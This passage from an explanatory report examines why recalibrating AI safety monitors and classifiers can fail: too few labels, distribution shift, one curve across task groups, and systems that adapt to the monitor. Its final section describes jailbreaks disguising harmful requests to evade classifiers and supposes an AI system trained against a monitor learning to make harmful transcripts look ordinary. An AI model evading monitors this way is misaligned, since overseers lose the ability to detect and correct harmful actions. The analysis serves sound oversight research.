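Under the principle, however, a forecast's sharpness counts only if the forecast is calibrated, so the level still matters. Monitor A as issued is very sharp but not calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues add a similar proviso, that the forecast that discriminates best has the greatest potential if recalibration is an option. It is an option only if the company has enough labels, conditions stay stable, one curve suits every group of cases, and the overseen systems don't adapt to the monitor.

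### Enough labelled cases

The precision of an observed harm rate depends mainly on how many harmful cases the sample contains. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, a company needs about 220 labelled transcripts at Monitor A's top score, 2,300 at its middle score and 108,000 at its lowest. Each sample would contain about 70 to 100 harmful transcripts.

A decision may need far fewer audits than an estimate of the rate. At the earlier prices, the company only has to know whether the rate at A's lowest score is below the 2% threshold, and 149 clean audits are enough to show that it is. There is an 88% chance that 149 random transcripts from that group will all be clean. Correcting the level therefore takes few audits when the true risk is far from the threshold, but very many when the company needs to know the low rate itself. Random audits by score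 band can supply the labels for both purposes.

The sample also needs harmless cases. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) adjusted a Polish safety classifier using part of a benchmark in which 97% of the prompts concern crime and none are wholly safe. The fitted temperature for the crime category was 4.3, and the threshold was 0.025. A typical safe text, which had scored about 4%, then scored about 30%, so the classifier flagged every safe text as criminal. Refitting on a mixed sample cut the share of safe texts flagged to 5.5%, but the classifier's F1 on the harmful benchmark, averaged over the categories of harm, fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

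### Changed conditions

Guo and colleagues assume that later cases come from the same distribution as those used for fitting. This did not hold when an earlier version of the Polish classifier was tested on the new benchmark. The classifier still ranked texts well in three of its five categories, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, but the average score of harmful texts fell from 0.78 to 0.21 for sexual content and from 0.81 to 0.27 for self-harm. Although the scores were mostly wrong in level rather than ranking, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on the old data raised the average F1 only from 0.18 to 0.22. Thresholds chosen on the benchmark itself gave 0.60, which is an optimistic estimate because they were tested on the same data used to choose them.

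Górski and colleagues report that temperature scaling worked where those two methods failed, but they fitted the temperatures on the new benchmark and the other corrections on old data. They credit temperature scaling with raising the F1 of their final version from 0.60 to 0.70, compared with tuned thresholds alone. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so freely chosen thresholds could have flagged the same texts without it. All the thresholds they list are multiples of 0.025, so it may have helped only by spreading out scores that were too close together for such a coarse search.

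In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested the same problem more broadly. Language-model judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarising. In the main test, they corrected eight small judges using 24 labelled answers from one domain and applied the correction to another. They also fitted corrections to 16 labelled answers from the new domain.

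| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | Old domain | −0.05 | 34% |
| Isotonic | Old domain | −0.08 | 33% |
| Temperature | Old domain | −0.15 | 13% |
| Platt | 16 answers from new domain | −0.14 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from new domain | −0.17 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the right domain worked better than 24 from the wrong one. But the judges started with an average Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, and the best correction brought them only to 0.24. Most of the gain probably came from making extreme scores more moderate. The judges' average AUROC was 0.61, so their scores had little resolution even when the level was corrected. Platt scaling and isotonic regression each lowered the average AUROC to 0.59, because a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope of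 almost zero, which gave nearly every answer the same score, and isotonic regression created ties.

Platt scaling fitted on an old domain tended to do more harm to judges whose scores were better to begin with. It made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers for four larger judges, and it also made the score worse on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 16 answers from the new domain, Platt scaling improved the average score for the four judges and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Afrin and Shihab treat this trend as suggestive, since they tested only one frontier model.

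No method is guaranteed to correct the level without labels or further assumptions, as Afrin and Shihab prove with a simple example. Suppose every answer in the new domain looks the same to the judge, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any correction gives the same estimate in both and is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

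Improving the average level of the scores may not improve decisions. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted only answers with a score of at least 0.5. Under this rule, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of the decisions, although the same method had improved the average Brier score in the main test.

Sometimes the change also damages the ranking. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor that checks for misalignment while a developer trains a model further. The monitor failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not restore a comparable balance between detections and false alarms. Methods that use only the ranking also depend on stable conditions, as in Gao's case, where the thresholds failed to carry over.

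Companies can watch for such changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses isotonic regression to convert a judge's scores into expected outcomes, and tests whether the conversion still holds for a new model or setting. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks stated probabilities against outcomes as they arrive, but takes much longer to detect drift that affects only part of the data. The detector in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* doesn't require outcomes, but without recalibration its false alarms rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic. The same paper found that a routine setting can invalidate the scores altogether. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts, and the software recorded a default score each time. A correction fitted to real scores would convert that default into a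 plausible but meaningless risk estimate.

### One curve for several groups

Suppose 1,000 transcripts have a score of 0.9, and a company corrects that score to the overall harm rate of 8%.

| Type of task | Transcripts scored 0.9 | Harmful | True rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 800 | 8 | 1% | 8% |
| Security testing | 200 | 72 | 36% | 8% |
| Together | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 8% |

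The reliability diagram for all the transcripts shows perfect calibration at this score, but the corrected score is eight times too high for coding and less than a quarter of the true rate for security testing. If the company reviews every transcript with a corrected score above 2%, it spends 800 units on the coding transcripts to prevent losses of 400. If it halts tasks with a corrected score above 10%, it halts none of the security tasks, though more than a third of them are harmful.

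A separate correction for each group would fix both errors. It would also improve the ranking, because transcripts that were tied at 8% would now score 1% or 36%, depending on their group. So the claim that nobody can add resolution afterwards applies only to corrections that use the score alone. A correction that also uses the type of task can separate cases that the original tool could not.

Evidence from safety classifiers suggests that groups can differ by this much. When Liu and colleagues used one temperature for all ten chatbots, the range of WildGuard's calibration error went from 9–37% to 7–35%. The lowest and highest figures are rough because each comes from about 60 responses, but a single temperature clearly did little to narrow the range.

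Multicalibration means calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. Dedicated methods have theoretical guarantees, but *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites evidence that Platt and temperature scaling can perform about as well in practice. This is more likely when the groups need similar corrections. In the example above, no function of the score alone could assign different risks to the two types of task at the same score. Fitting a separate correction for each group requires harmful cases from every group, and the company has only eight from coding at this score.

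### Systems that adapt to the monitor

People who write jailbreaks already disguise harmful requests to get past safety classifiers. On such requests, the six classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of 50.8%. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 49.1%, and contextual calibration to 43.9%. If a classifier gives a disguised harmful request a low probability of harm, a higher temperature can raise that probability towards 50% but never past it.

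An AI system trained against a monitor may adapt too, even if nobody intends it. If 50 of the 60 harmful transcripts that Monitor A scored 0.9 came to look ordinary and scored 0.1 instead, the harm rate at the lowest score would rise from 0.09% to 0.64%. A correction fitted before the change would then understate the risk at that score about sevenfold. The harm rate at the top score would fall from 30% to 7%, and the resolution term from 0.0018 to 0.0001.

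New labels would let the company correct the level again, but they wouldn't restore the lost resolution. The first 150 reviews would find 10 harmful transcripts, compared with about 45 before.
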